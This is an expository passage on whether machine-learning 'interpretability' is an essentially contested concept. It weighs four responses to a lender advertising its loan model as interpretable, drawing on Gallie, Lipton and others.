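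| Gallie's condition | Whether interpretability meets it |
|---|---|
| The word expresses approval | Usually, though a lender that fears gaming may want less of it |
| The thing it approves of has several parts | Yes, such as small size, readable inputs and well-understood training |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes, as with the huge linear model and the tree |
| The concept can change as circumstances change | Yes, for example when models began to write out their reasons |
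| Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word | Sometimes, but many papers do not say which use they intend |
| All sides accept the authority of an original example | Doubtful, since few people treat a small linear model as the standard for neural networks |
| Competition between the sides helps to develop what the example achieved | Unclear |

Gallie included the last two conditions to distinguish contested concepts from confused ones. People who disagree about democracy can appeal to the same historical struggles against tyranny, but interpretability researchers have no such shared example. By Gallie's standard, much of the dispute over interpretability looks like confusion, which people can reduce by saying what they mean. But part of the dispute may last even after they do. Lipton calls the question of which senses are important normative, and a bank's developers and the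 applicants it refused could understand each other perfectly and still disagree about whose needs should come first.

### Four responses

Suppose a lender uses the deep decision tree and advertises, "This loan model is interpretable."

The most radical response is to drop the word. As Beisbart and Räz report, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people can describe the goals of interpretability without using the term, and should pursue those goals directly. The lender would then have to write something like "Our staff can find a wrongly recorded answer in a refused application within five minutes" or "We checked every leaf and found no rule that treats women worse than men". Either statement is easier to test than the original. In *Why Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez similarly compares wanting interpretability to wanting "good predictions". Both wishes are reasonable but vague,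 and researchers have to turn them into specific needs. For predictions, these could be high average accuracy or high sensitivity (the share of real cases that a test detects).

Beisbart and Räz think that Krishnan gives up the word too quickly. They write that interpretability may be valuable in itself, although they admit that people usually try to understand only what they find worth studying. They also suggest that it may be useful for many purposes, as money is. This second reply is stronger, because people save money before they know what they will need, and the pneumonia researchers similarly could not have made finding the asthma rule a goal before they read it. Unlike money, though, which can buy anything on sale, one kind of interpretability may be useless for a given purpose.

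Lipton would let the lender call its model interpretable if it said each time which sense it meant. The advertisement might read, "Every question in our model has a plain meaning, and a clerk can work through one decision by hand, but not the whole model." The lender can prove this by publishing the questions. A claim of post-hoc interpretability would need a stated objective and evidence. Stating the sense takes only a sentence or two, but it lets sellers choose the one that makes their product look best. The owner of the huge linear model could truthfully call it interpretable in the sense of algorithmic transparency. In a later essay, Lipton partly answers this objection by also asking researchers to find out what the people affected want and whether current methods can provide it.

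Such a choice is harder to hide if the claim also names a person and a purpose. Saeed and Omlin include an audience and its need in their definitions. The lender would then have to test the tree with each group. To use invented figures, it might report that 90 out of 100 loan officers correctly predicted the tree's decision on a new application, but only 30 out of 100 refused applicants could name a change that would get them approved. The tree would then suit the staff better than the customers. However, every group and task needs its own test, and the lender can still choose whom to test. Leblanc calls the person who assesses a model's interpretability the judge, and a lender that appointed its own developers as judges would probably get a good result.

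The remaining response is to stipulate one technical meaning. Laub and colleagues suggest that experts in each industry could set the constraints, and that a model should count as interpretable only if it meets all of them. If lending experts required plain questions and no more than 20 of them per decision, the tree would pass, but it would fail if they also limited it to 50 leaves. Anyone who applied the rules would reach the same verdict, which makes this response attractive for regulation. One person whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed also wanted an agreed definition, because consumer tools can affect people's lives.

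But stipulating definitions produces many of them, and the same model can meet one and fail another. The lender's tree would fail the six requirements for insurance pricing whatever its size, because they include smooth predictions and a tree's output jumps at every cut-off. Under the physicists' definition, which concerns a model's structure and inner workings, the same tree would do well if the lender published it in full. A refused applicant who reads the advertisement is unlikely to know any of these definitions and may expect to learn why the lender refused her.

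The responses can also be combined. A regulator could test which requirements help applicants and make those binding. The lender could then state which of them its tree meets, without having to call the tree interpretable.
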